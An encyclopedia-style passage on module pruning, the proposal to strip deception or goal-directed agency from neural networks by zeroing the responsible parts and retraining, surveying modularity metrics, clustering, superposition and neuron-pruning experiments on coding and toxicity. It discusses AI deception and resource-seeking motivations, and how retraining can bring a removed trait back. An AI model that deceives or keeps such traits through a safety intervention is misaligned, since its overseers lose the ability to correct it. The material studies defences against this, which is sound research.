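# Module pruning: removing an unwanted trait from a neural network by zeroing part of it and retraining the rest

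## The 2021 proposal and what it assumes

Module pruning is a proposed technique for removing an unwanted trait from a trained neural network. Engineers would find the part of the network that produces the trait, set its weights to zero, and then train the rest until the network's useful abilities return. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed and named the technique in "Emergent modularity and safety", a short LessWrong post dated 21 October 2021. He mainly had in mind goal-directed agency and deception. A system has goal-directed agency if it chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome that the system itself represents. It deceives if it leads another party to believe something that is false according to the system's own information.

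Ordinary pruning, which dates from the 1980s, reduces the memory and computation a network needs. Engineers score the network's weights for importance and delete the least important. Ngo proposed instead to delete the weights that matter most for a particular trait.

### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neuron is a small mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*:

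a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output *a* is the neuron's activation. It varies from one input to the next, while the network's weights stay the same until someone trains the network further.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. A transformer layer contains a block of ordinary neurons and several attention heads. An attention head computes how relevant the other tokens in a passage are to a given token and brings in information from each in proportion to its relevance. Heads and neurons both add their outputs to the token's list of numbers, which later layers take as input. Deleting one head or neuron therefore subtracts one term from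 a sum and leaves the other terms in place. Researchers call this removal ablation, whether they zero weights or fix activations at a constant value.

Training begins with random weights. The engineers define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

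w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here *L* is the loss and η sets the step size. Pre-training is the first and longest round of training, usually on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from the pre-trained weights and uses different, more specific data.

The training procedure does not assign functions to particular neurons. If parts of a trained network specialize in different functions, they do so as a by-product of lowering the loss, and Ngo's proposal depends on this specialization.

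### From brain regions to modules

Ngo started from neuroscience. Researchers have mapped many skills, including language use, memory consolidation and emotional responses, to regions of the human brain. Part of the evidence comes from lesions, because damage to one region can remove one ability and leave others largely intact. Such a map shows where a skill is located but explains little about how the region works. Ngo argued that knowing the location might be enough for safety purposes.

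Ngo distinguished two ways in which a machine learning system can have modules. In architectural modularity, the designers build the system from several networks and train them on different objectives. Emergent modularity develops inside a single network during training. Ngo wanted the emergent kind, and he required that the weights form a modular structure and that the modules correspond to particular functions. A module might be large and broad, comparable to the human visual system, or small and specific. His definition was less strict than that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose theory of the mind describes modules as sealed off from information held elsewhere. Ngo's modules may exchange information freely with the rest of the network. This makes them more likely to exist but harder to remove cleanly, because other parts of the network may have come to depend on the information they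 send.

For the structural requirement, Ngo used a definition that Daniel Filan and colleagues had given earlier in 2021. A network is modular to the extent that its neurons can be divided into sets with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Ngo allowed that a module could in theory be scattered across the whole network, with only weak links between its neurons. In practice, he thought, if modules exist, researchers should probably expect to find them from the pattern of connections.

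He called the evidence mixed on whether modules of this kind match functions. He cited 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues as support, because it found small circuits inside image-recognition networks that compute things a person can name. He also counted the lesion evidence as support, to the extent that artificial networks resemble brains. But Olah's team had also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and he cited these as evidence against the match. Zeroing such a neuron to remove one function would damage whatever else it does.

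Ngo proposed that if structural modules do carry out separate functions, researchers could look for the ones responsible for agency or "perhaps even" for deception, and set their weights to zero. He considered this a much more achievable aim for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside networks) than reading a network's specific thoughts. He suggested that very crude monitoring of activations might be enough to locate many modules, as it is in humans.

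The 2021 proposal predicts that removing a large piece of a network would also hurt its performance on wanted tasks, so it adds retraining in the hope that this would restore the useful functions "without fully recreating the modules we're worried about". The word "fully" means that the proposal could count as a success even if the module partly returned.

His worked example was offensive language. A model trained on a large body of internet text picks it up, because nobody can remove all of it from so much text. If researchers could identify the small clusters of neurons most responsible for encoding it, they could zero those parameters and continue training on a smaller body of text that they trust more. This text would contain little that rewards the network for rebuilding what it lost, and the expensive pre-training would still supply most of the network's ability.

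Ngo called this example "quite speculative" and expected the principle to apply more straightforwardly to agents that learn in environments full of other agents, where they might acquire aggression or deception. His interest in that case goes back to *Multi-agent safety*, the first post in the series that ends with "Emergent modularity and safety", where he worried that a goal reinforced repeatedly over a very long pre-training period would be hard to remove with later training. He thought this especially likely for motivations that help in almost any situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions. Pruning looks attractive if fine-tuning cannot remove such a motivation, but the fact that it is useful so broadly is a reason to doubt that it would be confined to one removable part of the network.

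He ended with an idea he called counterintuitive. Training agents to misbehave in limited ways might lead them to develop a specific module for the misbehaviour, which engineers could then remove. Researchers have since pursued the related idea of deciding in advance where an ability will form. For example, the AI company Anthropic has described a method called GRAM, which adds groups of extra neurons to a model and lets only the matching group learn from text on a topic such as virology.

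Ngo wrote that people should be "very uncertain" whether the skills they care about will correspond directly to modules in advanced AI systems, and he reported no experiment of his own. In his introduction to the series, *Shaping safer goals*, he described every technique in it as "speculative brainstorming" and said he was not confident in any of them as a research direction, though he would be excited to see people explore them.

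### Four conditions

Ngo did not lay his proposal out as a list of premises, but it needs all of the following to hold.

Condition 1: The trait has a module, meaning a set of weights or neurons that together carry out that one function.

Condition 2: Researchers can find the module.

Condition 3: Setting its weights to zero removes the trait, at a tolerable cost to other abilities.

Condition 4: Retraining restores the wanted tasks and does not restore the trait.

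These assumptions can fail separately. A trait's module might be spread so thinly that no search finds it. Or researchers might find neurons that are active whenever a model deceives, zero them, and see the deception continue because another part of the network can do the same work. A reader of Ngo's post reasoned that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, should leave a network with redundant sub-networks in different places, "all doing the same thing".

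Ngo expected to locate modules by their connections, which adds the assumption that structural modules are also functional ones. Structural modules are groups of neurons strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. Pruning needs functional modules, whose removal damages one ability and largely spares the others. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) describes networks built from two dense halves that had to communicate to solve a task. The researchers varied the number of connections between the halves, and the halves specialised when those connections were extremely sparse. Moderate structural separation did not indicate that the halves did different jobs, a lesson the researchers drew for brains as well as artificial networks. A clustering algorithm could therefore return distinct groups of neurons that are useless as pruning targets.

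Retraining can also bring the unwanted trait back, because gradient descent lowers the loss by whatever route is available, regardless of which abilities the engineers wanted to remove. If they zero all of a neuron's incoming weights, its bias and all its outgoing weights, its activation is also zero with the activation functions most networks use. The gradient on each outgoing weight is proportional to that activation, and the gradient on each incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weights, so both gradients are zero and the neuron stays dead. If the engineers zero only some of the neuron's weights, gradient descent can move them away from zero again unless the engineers hold them there. Ngo did not specify which he intended. In either case, the surviving neurons can take over the lost function if doing so lowers the loss.

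Whether relearning a trait lowers the loss depends on the trait and the retraining data. Relearning insults would do little to lower the loss on clean text. Agency is a harder case. A system that has to finish long tasks in a changing environment may do better by choosing actions for their effects, so the retraining that restores its skill could also reward the trait the engineers removed. This is the main reason that success with offensive language would not show that the method works for the traits Ngo cared about most.

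### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Before training, engineers can filter out the data from which a model would learn the trait. Ngo objected that data are hard to control at the scale of pre-training. Filtering also does little when a model develops a trait because it is useful, rather than by copying examples. Refusal training takes place afterwards and rewards better outputs, typically through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers guide the training. Activation steering adds a chosen adjustment to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

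*Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, another LessWrong post, raises the standard worry that, for subtle matters such as deception or power-seeking, feedback training and steering may fix the "symptoms" on examples that resemble the training data but leave the underlying cause in place. It suggests identifying independent modules inside the network and separating them. Like Ngo's proposal, this is possible only if the modules exist. Module pruning can also have the same problem as feedback training and steering, because it ends with ordinary training, which can suppress a trait that the zeroing failed to remove.

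### Objections from readers

Most of the argument under Ngo's post concerned its first sentence, where he had originally written that people should expect to understand large neural networks in roughly the ways they understand brains, unless they have specific reasons to think otherwise. One commenter asked why, since neuroscientists have no direct access to all of a brain's parameters and cannot yet simulate a brain, "let alone take a gradient", whereas researchers can do all of this with an artificial network. Ngo replied that engineers modelled neural networks on brains, that both learn over time and form distributed representations at very large scale, and that brains were a better anchor than other machine learning methods such as support vector machines. This did not persuade the commenter, because networks may resemble brains more than they resemble support vector machines and people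 may still understand them in some third way.

Another reader found the sentence almost tautological, because the clause about exceptions would let someone say the same of houses. Ngo compared his claim to a base rate in forecasting, a starting estimate that specific evidence then shifts. A third reader suggested he drop the opening, because the evidence of modularity in brains and trained networks was stronger than the analogy. Ngo rewrote the opening to make a weaker claim, that knowledge of one kind of network is often a good starting point for reasoning about the other. He said he still believed the original claim but did not think it worth defending there.

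The critic's point about access doesn't count against the technique. Complete access to the weights gives researchers finer tools than lesions ever gave neurologists, which can only help them find and cut a module. But Ngo needed the analogy to support the existence of modules, and the doubts about it matter more there. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", although computational neuroscientists in the same article thought both fields could still learn a lot from the comparison. Cobb's remark weakens the inference from brains to networks, but it isn't evidence that trained networks lack modules.

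A commenter raised a more specific objection about wiring. In a brain, neighbouring neurons communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which could favour the growth of modules because they reduce the number of connections the brain needs. Standard artificial networks have no such pressure. Their layers are often fully connected, and the neurons in a layer have no location, so an engineer can shuffle them along with their weights without changing the function the network computes.

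Liu, Gan and Tegmark later supplied the missing pressure in *Seeing is Believing*. They gave each neuron a position in space and added to the loss a penalty proportional to the length of each connection. On many simple tasks, including symbolic formulas and small classification problems, the trained networks had modules visible to the naked eye. This supports the commenter's account of where modules can come from. It gives less support to Ngo's hope of finding modules in networks trained in the usual way, without such a penalty. But pressure for short connections may not be the only cause of modularity. Biologists have no agreed explanation for modularity in living things, according to LessWrong's index page, and one leading theory attributes it to goals that vary over time in a modular way. If that theory is right, training on many tasks with shared parts might produce modules even without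 a penalty on connection length.

Readers also questioned the direct evidence from artificial networks. One worried about the pictures Olah's team used to interpret neurons, because random directions, each a mixture of many neurons' activations, often yield pictures that look just as meaningful. If so, there is no special reason to treat the single neuron as the unit of function, and a module made of whole neurons could be the wrong thing to cut. Filan and colleagues used a score called n-cut, which is lower when clusters of neurons are easier to separate. Some training methods had lowered it from about 11 to 8, but the same reader could not tell whether that drop was significant.

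## Do trained networks contain separable modules?

The fall in n-cut from about 11 to 8 is hard to judge without knowing how researchers compute the score. Both common measures of structural modularity treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight.

### Q and the normalised cut

The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the neurons into groups. For each group, one divides the weight of the connections leaving it by the total connection weight of its members, and then adds up the results:

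n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving group i) / (total connection weight of the members of group i)

A group's total counts each link inside the group twice, once for the neuron at each end. For example, six neurons could form two groups of three, with a link of weight 1 between every pair inside a group and a single link between the groups. Each group's three internal links add 6 to its total. If the link between the groups has weight 0.1, each total is 6.1 and the n-cut is 0.1/6.1 + 0.1/6.1 = 0.033. If that link has weight 1, each total is 7 and the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286.

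Q, a measure from network science, is higher for more modular networks. It takes the share of connection weight that lies inside the groups and subtracts the share one would expect if the neurons kept their total connection weights but linked up at random:

Q = Σᵢ [(share of weight inside group i) − (group i's share of total connection weight)²]

For the same six neurons, Q is 0.48 with the weak link and 0.36 with the strong one. Two equal groups with no link would score 0.5. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) computes Q from the similarity between units instead of from weights, so a high score there means the units fall into groups whose members behave alike, whether or not strong connections join them.

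Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), gives a simpler way to read the n-cut. Dividing it by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. Filan's team used 12 groups, so a score of 11 means that about 92% of the weight goes to other groups, which is what twelve equal groups drawn at random from an evenly connected network would give. A score of 8 means about 67%. The fall was therefore a real change, but even at 8, a typical group had about twice as much connection weight going to other groups as staying inside it.

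### Clusters in image networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They divided each network into clusters with spectral clustering, an algorithm that approximately minimises the n-cut. Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some extent, so they also clustered 50 copies of each network in which the weights within each layer had been shuffled, which changes their arrangement but not their values. If a network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the distribution of its weights alone cannot explain its structure.

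Before training, these networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. In one set of runs in Filan's thesis, networks that had learned the digits and then lost 90% of their weights to ordinary pruning had n-cuts of about 8.9, or 8.4 if they had also trained with dropout. Part of this drop comes from sparsity alone. Pruned networks scored about 9.3 even after training on random images that they could not learn, and their shuffled copies scored the same. The rest depends on learning, because networks that memorised a smaller set of random images had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. Dropout lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffled copies. It may also encourage redundant copies of a function, as Ngo's reader suspected, so some of these clusters could be duplicates.

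The results for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small reusable filters, were less consistent. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was usually no more clusterable than its shuffles unless the team combined dropout with pruning. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same method, had found that five of ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their shuffles. It described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". But Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

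With 4, 7 or 10 groups, the fully connected networks still tended to beat their shuffled versions, but with two groups none did so significantly. Whatever structure they have seems to consist of many small pieces rather than two clearly separate large parts.

If clusters form because parts of a network do different jobs, then tasks that divide naturally should produce more of them. The team tested this by training networks to add two digits shown side by side, modulo 10. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, these networks were more clustered than networks that saw two digits of the same class, but their absolute n-cut was no lower. In another test, networks learned both to recognise digits and to count vertical lines. Their score was 7.96, between the 7.36 of networks trained on lines alone and the 8.88 of networks trained on digits alone. If the networks had used separate regions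 for the two kinds of image, the score should have been lower than both. Filan concluded that no simple theory predicts which datasets produce clusters. This makes it seem less likely that varied training will produce modules on its own.

### Whether clusters do distinct jobs

In a follow-up study, the fourth chapter of Filan's thesis, researchers looked for local specialisation in the clusters, meaning that a part of the network performs a recognisable sub-task. As proxies, they measured importance (whether ablating a cluster reduced accuracy) and coherence (whether its neurons responded to similar features of the input). They compared each cluster with random groups of neurons of the same size in the same layer.

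Ablating clusters did more damage than ablating random groups, and it was easier to find an input that activated a whole cluster at once. But the clusters did not seem to specialise in particular classes of image. This is a problem for module pruning, because deleting one of these clusters would make the network worse at its task in general, when the engineer wants it to get worse at only one thing.

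Clusters found after training may simply be too weakly separated to specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, removed that doubt by building the separation in, in a published version of the two-halves experiment described above. Each half had 25 neurons and saw one handwritten digit. To solve the task, a half had to recognise its own digit and learn one bit about the other, namely whether it was odd or even. If a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the halves is active, then

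Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

A Q of 0.4, which counts as very modular, corresponds to *p* = 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections. Even in networks more modular than this, the halves specialised only weakly. The researchers found this whether they trained a second network to read each digit from each half, ablated a half, or checked which digit a half's activity followed.

Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because each digit then carried a good deal of information about the other. It was strongest when resources were scarce, for example when one half of the network was too small to recognise both digits. These are toy networks, but if the effect of correlation carries over to large ones, a trait that accompanies a useful skill throughout training is unlikely to form its own module.

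Another approach is to search directly for the weights that a function needs, without using the graph. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) froze a trained network and learned a mask that switched individual weights on or off, keeping only those needed for a chosen sub-task. These weights form a module defined by its function, and they can be scattered across the whole network. They found that common networks often fail to reuse such modules. A network that had to perform the same addition on two separate pairs of numbers tended to use different weights for each pair. Removing the weights behind an unwanted behaviour in one setting could therefore leave intact a second set that produces it in another.

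### Functions that share neurons

A function may also have no separable part because some neurons are polysemantic. Researchers usually attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record three features that rarely occur together. It can represent them as three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

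A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. When A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, and a threshold can discard the negative values. Zeroing the second neuron leaves A unchanged but turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so later layers can no longer tell them apart. Zeroing the first neuron instead deletes A and leaves B and C weakened but distinct. An engineer can therefore remove A from this network by zeroing a neuron, but cannot remove B this way without also losing the distinction between B and C.

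In a real layer, the overlap can be far greater. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary et al., 2025) notes that, by a standard theorem in geometry, the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons. A layer can therefore perform many distinct functions even if its neurons don't divide into groups that match those functions.

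Such functions may still be separable in another sense. In an experiment posted on a forum, researchers trained a small image classifier on pictures that each blended a handwritten digit with a random pattern, where the digit and the pattern always indicated the same label. The network scored about 95% on the blended pictures and more than 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, so it had learned both ways of solving the task. After further training to strengthen both, the researchers looked for weight changes that would break one and spare the other.

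The researchers used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply. To break one skill, they took a leading direction for that skill, subtracted its components along the leading directions for the other skill, and moved the weights along the remainder. Performance collapsed on the first skill but largely held up on the second. The researchers concluded that the two skills were independent, at least along these main directions.

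This is good evidence that an ordinary network can contain two separable functions, but weaker support for Ngo's procedure. The researchers did not expect dividing such networks by neurons to work. They separated combinations of many weights, which zeroing a group of neurons cannot delete. The method also needed a clean dataset for each skill. A version without such datasets worked on a small arithmetic network, but the researchers expected it to be the part least likely to extend to large models.

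### Training for clusters

If ordinary training leaves functions tangled, engineers can reward a network for keeping them apart. Golechha and colleagues first measured the default with a score of their own, the fraction of squared weight that stays inside clusters. For a CIFAR-10 network split into two clusters the best score was about 0.6, when a random split gives 0.5. They then divided layers into equal blocks in advance and changed the training loss to

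L = (ordinary loss) − λ · (fraction of squared weight inside blocks)

where λ sets how strongly the network gains from keeping its connections within blocks. No label tells a block what to do. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with all of its weight inside blocks.

On CIFAR-10, the team then deleted every connection that a given class did not need and counted what remained. The circuit left for each class had, on average, about 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Some clusters also appeared to specialise. One was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer.

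Their evidence from a language model is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned ordinary and modular versions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with four clusters, and tested each cluster with the other three switched off. In the ordinary version, no single cluster gave the right answer for about 30% of samples, compared with about 1% in the modular version. But for most samples in the modular version, two or three of the four clusters could each give the right answer alone. This looks more like redundancy than a division of labour, and redundancy is a problem for removal.

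Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, cite the cluster-reward work under a revised title and describe it as finding that the clusters do not reliably become more specialised than those of ordinary networks. They also ran the comparison themselves on 100 classes of ImageNet, with a layer of 512 neurons in four modules, and measured how much information the most active module gives about the image's class. On a scale from 0 to about 1.39, ordinary training scored 0.036 and the cluster reward 0.049.

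Their alternative keeps only the module with the strongest activation on for each image and sets the output of the others to zero. An added term in the loss, which doesn't use the class labels, encourages one module to be clearly the strongest for each image and the modules to be used evenly across images. The score rose to 0.649, and accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

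Ablation is the more informative test for pruning. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most, zeroed that module, and compared the loss of accuracy on the module's assigned classes with the loss on all others. The figures are in percentage points and cover two of the network's fully connected layers.

| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
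|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Cluster reward | 2 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Cluster reward | 3 | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 2 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Competition | 3 | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In layer 2, competition made the modules far more informative about the class but hardly changed how selective the damage was. The cluster reward did better there than its low information score suggests, although most of the classes belonged to one or two of its modules. In every row, ablation lowered accuracy on the other classes by at least nine points, in networks that were right only about 58% of the time before ablation. The researchers also found that when all modules stayed on during training, they came to respond to different classes but depended on one another and worked poorly alone. A module whose activity looks specialised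 can therefore still be hard to separate from the rest.

### Heads and experts in language models

Transformers come with ready-made parts, the attention heads, and a proof from October 2026 gives conditions under which training places a feature in just one of them. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, analysed a one-layer attention model with three heads, three input features and two tasks. Each head's contribution to a feature is the product

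c = o · v · tanh(q · k)

of four trained numbers. The loss depends only on the sum of the three heads' contributions, so an even split would do as well as any other. Training does not produce an even split if all the numbers start out very small. The gradient on each number is roughly proportional to the product of the other three, so a head with a slight early lead grows much faster than its rivals. Once it supplies the whole contribution, the error that drove the growth has gone and the other heads stay near zero.

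Each feature ends up in a random head, and one head can hold several. One of the model's three features is useful for the second task and harmful for the first. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, it ends up in a head that holds neither of the other two, and deleting that head reduces the first task's error to almost zero while quadrupling the second's. The theorem therefore allows for clean removal but does not guarantee it, and when there are more features than heads, some features must share a head. The theorem also excludes superposition by assumption, because the model's features are defined as separate directions that cannot mix. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism operates in real language models.

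Researchers tested three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters and either 576 or 672 attention heads. For each model on each of four benchmarks, they searched for up to three heads whose removal would improve the score, then checked the choice on questions they had not used in the search. Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Evidently a few heads can interfere with a task, though the results don't show what else those heads do.

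An earlier 2026 study by Bair and others, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, is more relevant to pruning. It found small sets of heads in language models whose joint ablation badly damaged performance on one task but largely preserved it on unrelated ones. This is the most encouraging result so far for Ngo's proposal, because these sets fit the definition of a functional module and were found in language models. The abilities tested were benchmark skills, which have clear right answers and easily collected examples.

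Mixture-of-experts models have more explicit divisions. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each input to one or a few of them. Designers separate the experts, but training determines what each one does. Rossigneux and Haroun caution that separate experts can still represent the same information redundantly. When they added a learned router to their image network, its four modules were about as informative as those trained by competition. With sixteen modules, accuracy was 51% with the router and 56.8% with competition, and the router's modules were also less informative. For language models, Golechha and colleagues point to MONET, a 2024 design in which many experts learn to handle different types of input without people assigning them tasks. An expert that handles one type of input is easy to delete. But deception or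 goal-directedness could appear in any type of input, so there is no reason to expect a router that sorts by topic to concentrate either in one expert.

### What counts as a module for removal

Béna and Goodman draw four criteria for a functional module from Fodor's work: it carries out one part of a larger function, it responds only to certain inputs, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has limited access to information elsewhere. Removal depends on the third criterion, because even a module with little access to outside information is a bad target if everything else needs its output.

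For pruning, then, a set of weights *S* is a module for an ability *T* if two things hold when *S* is zero:

performance on T ≈ performance of a network that never learned T

performance on every other wanted ability ≈ its original level

The engineers have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. They also need to check that *S* does better on both counts than random sets of the same size, and to test *S* on inputs they did not use to find it, in case the network has a second copy of the ability that it uses in other circumstances. Ablating one part at a time can miss such copies, because either of two redundant parts will look unnecessary while the other is working. The definition does not require the weights in *S* to be close together or strongly connected, so a search that scores weights by their effect on *T* may succeed where clustering fails.

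## Finding a module and setting its weights to zero

Engineers can use two datasets to find the parts of a network that an ability depends on. The forget set contains examples of the ability they want to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what they want to keep. A program runs the network on both sets, scores each part by how much more it matters for the forget set than for the retain set, and zeroes the parts with the highest scores. Researchers have tried this with whole neurons, single weights and the connections between larger components.

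### Whole neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deleted neurons from language models of up to about 7 billion parameters, a method they called selective pruning. They had noticed that most neurons in a transformer have activations close to zero on most inputs. They therefore treated zero as a neuron's default state, and measured its importance for a dataset by how far its activation departs from zero there. If *z* is the neuron's activation on one of the *N* tokens in the dataset, their four measures are:

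frequency = share of tokens on which z > 0

mean absolute activation = (1/N) Σ |z|

root mean square = √[(1/N) Σ z²]

standard deviation = √[(1/N) Σ (z − average z)²]

The standard deviation reflects the idea that a neuron with a constant output carries no information, however large that output is. The mean absolute activation gave the most reliable results, so they used it for most of their experiments. They then ranked the neurons by a ratio:

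score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has a mean absolute activation of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text, and another has 1.2 on code and 1.0 on text. Ignoring ε, the first scores 9 and the second 1.2, so the program deletes the first neuron earlier. The second is more active on code but scores lower because it is almost as active on text. The ratio can also mislead, since a neuron with activations of 0.009 and 0.001 scores 9 too, but deleting it would change almost nothing.

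To delete a neuron, the program sets its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights to zero. Gradient descent then cannot revive the neuron itself. The program removes 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks (the blocks of ordinary neurons), runs the smaller network on both datasets again, recalculates every score and removes the next 2%. It recalculates the scores because other parts of a network sometimes start doing what a deleted part did. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons according to their original scores, the results were similar at first, but late in the process the model got better at code as they deleted more neurons.

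The main test tried to remove coding skill while keeping general text prediction. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced it on general text by 20%. Limiting the loss on text to 5% limited the reduction on code to about 35%. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text badly, and it doubled on general text when it rose 64-fold on code. The losses grew fairly smoothly as more neurons were set to zero. If coding had a cleanly separate module, we would expect accuracy on code to collapse in the first few steps while accuracy on text stayed level.

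The trade-off depends on the task. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from text, and recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else. In an image classifier with 100 classes, selective pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the remaining classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

The result also depends on which neurons the program is allowed to delete. Pochinkov and Schoots compared neurons inside attention heads with those outside them. For each kind, they measured the largest difference they could produce between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on text.

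| Model | Dropout in training | Gap, feed-forward neurons | Gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 10% | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 10% | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Deleting whole attention heads worked less well than deleting attention neurons. On a slightly different accuracy measure, it produced gaps of 15 to 19 points, compared with 35 to 38 for neurons. The small sets of heads that Bair and others found for benchmark skills may therefore not be typical of an ability as broad as coding.

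Abilities were harder to separate in Pythia, the only one of the four language models trained without dropout, than in the other three. Like Ngo's reader, Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to create redundant copies and make abilities harder to separate. They suggest that it makes individual neurons more specialised, but the models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

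*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) offers one way to reconcile this result with the worry about redundancy. They argued that a network trained with dropout needs only enough copies of a function to survive losing the fraction of neurons that dropout switches off. Their small digit-recognition networks lost little accuracy until ablation passed that fraction, after which networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly. If dropout of 10% produces only a few copies, a search that recalculates its scores after every cut could find them one after another.

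### Toxicity, and what the neuron results leave open

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove toxic language, which is close to Ngo's example. They used online comments with toxicity ratings to choose which neurons to delete, then had each model write 1,000 continuations of a single prompt. For GPT-2 Large, they deleted attention neurons until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, which meant deleting 6.5% of them. For Llama 2, they deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

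| Model | Toxic outputs | Mean toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, original | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-2 Large, pruned | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 1.5% | 0.06 | 7.90 | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, pruned | 0.0% | 0.03 | 7.94 | 33.0% |

Removing toxicity harms the models' general performance much less than removing coding ability does. A competing method, which fine-tunes a model to be toxic and then subtracts the resulting weight changes, had reduced GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. But one prompt per model is a narrow test, and the original models were rarely toxic on these prompts. Llama 2, for example, produced only 15 toxic outputs before pruning and none after.

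After a second pruning step of the same size, Llama 2's MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that this step had deleted a few feed-forward neurons that had very large activations and were essential to the whole model. The garbled output scored below the toxicity threshold, so the step would have looked like a success if judged only by the share of toxic outputs.

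The researchers did not test whether retraining brings a removed ability back, because retraining large models is expensive. They hypothesised that pruning was more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it. They also left open whether they had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

Scoring neurons by activity has a more basic weakness, because a neuron can be active without having much effect on later layers. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit in an image network preferred one class, then ablated the units one at a time. In digit-recognition networks, the strength of a unit's preference hardly predicted the damage from removing it (correlation 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They measured damage to overall performance,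 so a selective unit could still matter for its own class. But their result is a reason to score parts by their effect on the output.

Experiments with language models suggest the same conclusion. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a forum report on eight months of experiments in removing abilities, lists deleting neurons that are active on the forget task and inactive on retain tasks among its failed methods. The list also includes deleting individual weights by importance, though the report says this worked "much better than ablating neurons, because it's more granular". The methods on the list usually failed because a little fine-tuning restored the ability.

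### Individual weights

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for the individual weights behind coding in three language models. They scored each weight *w* by

importance of w = Σ over domains | w × Σ over texts in the domain (∂L/∂w) |

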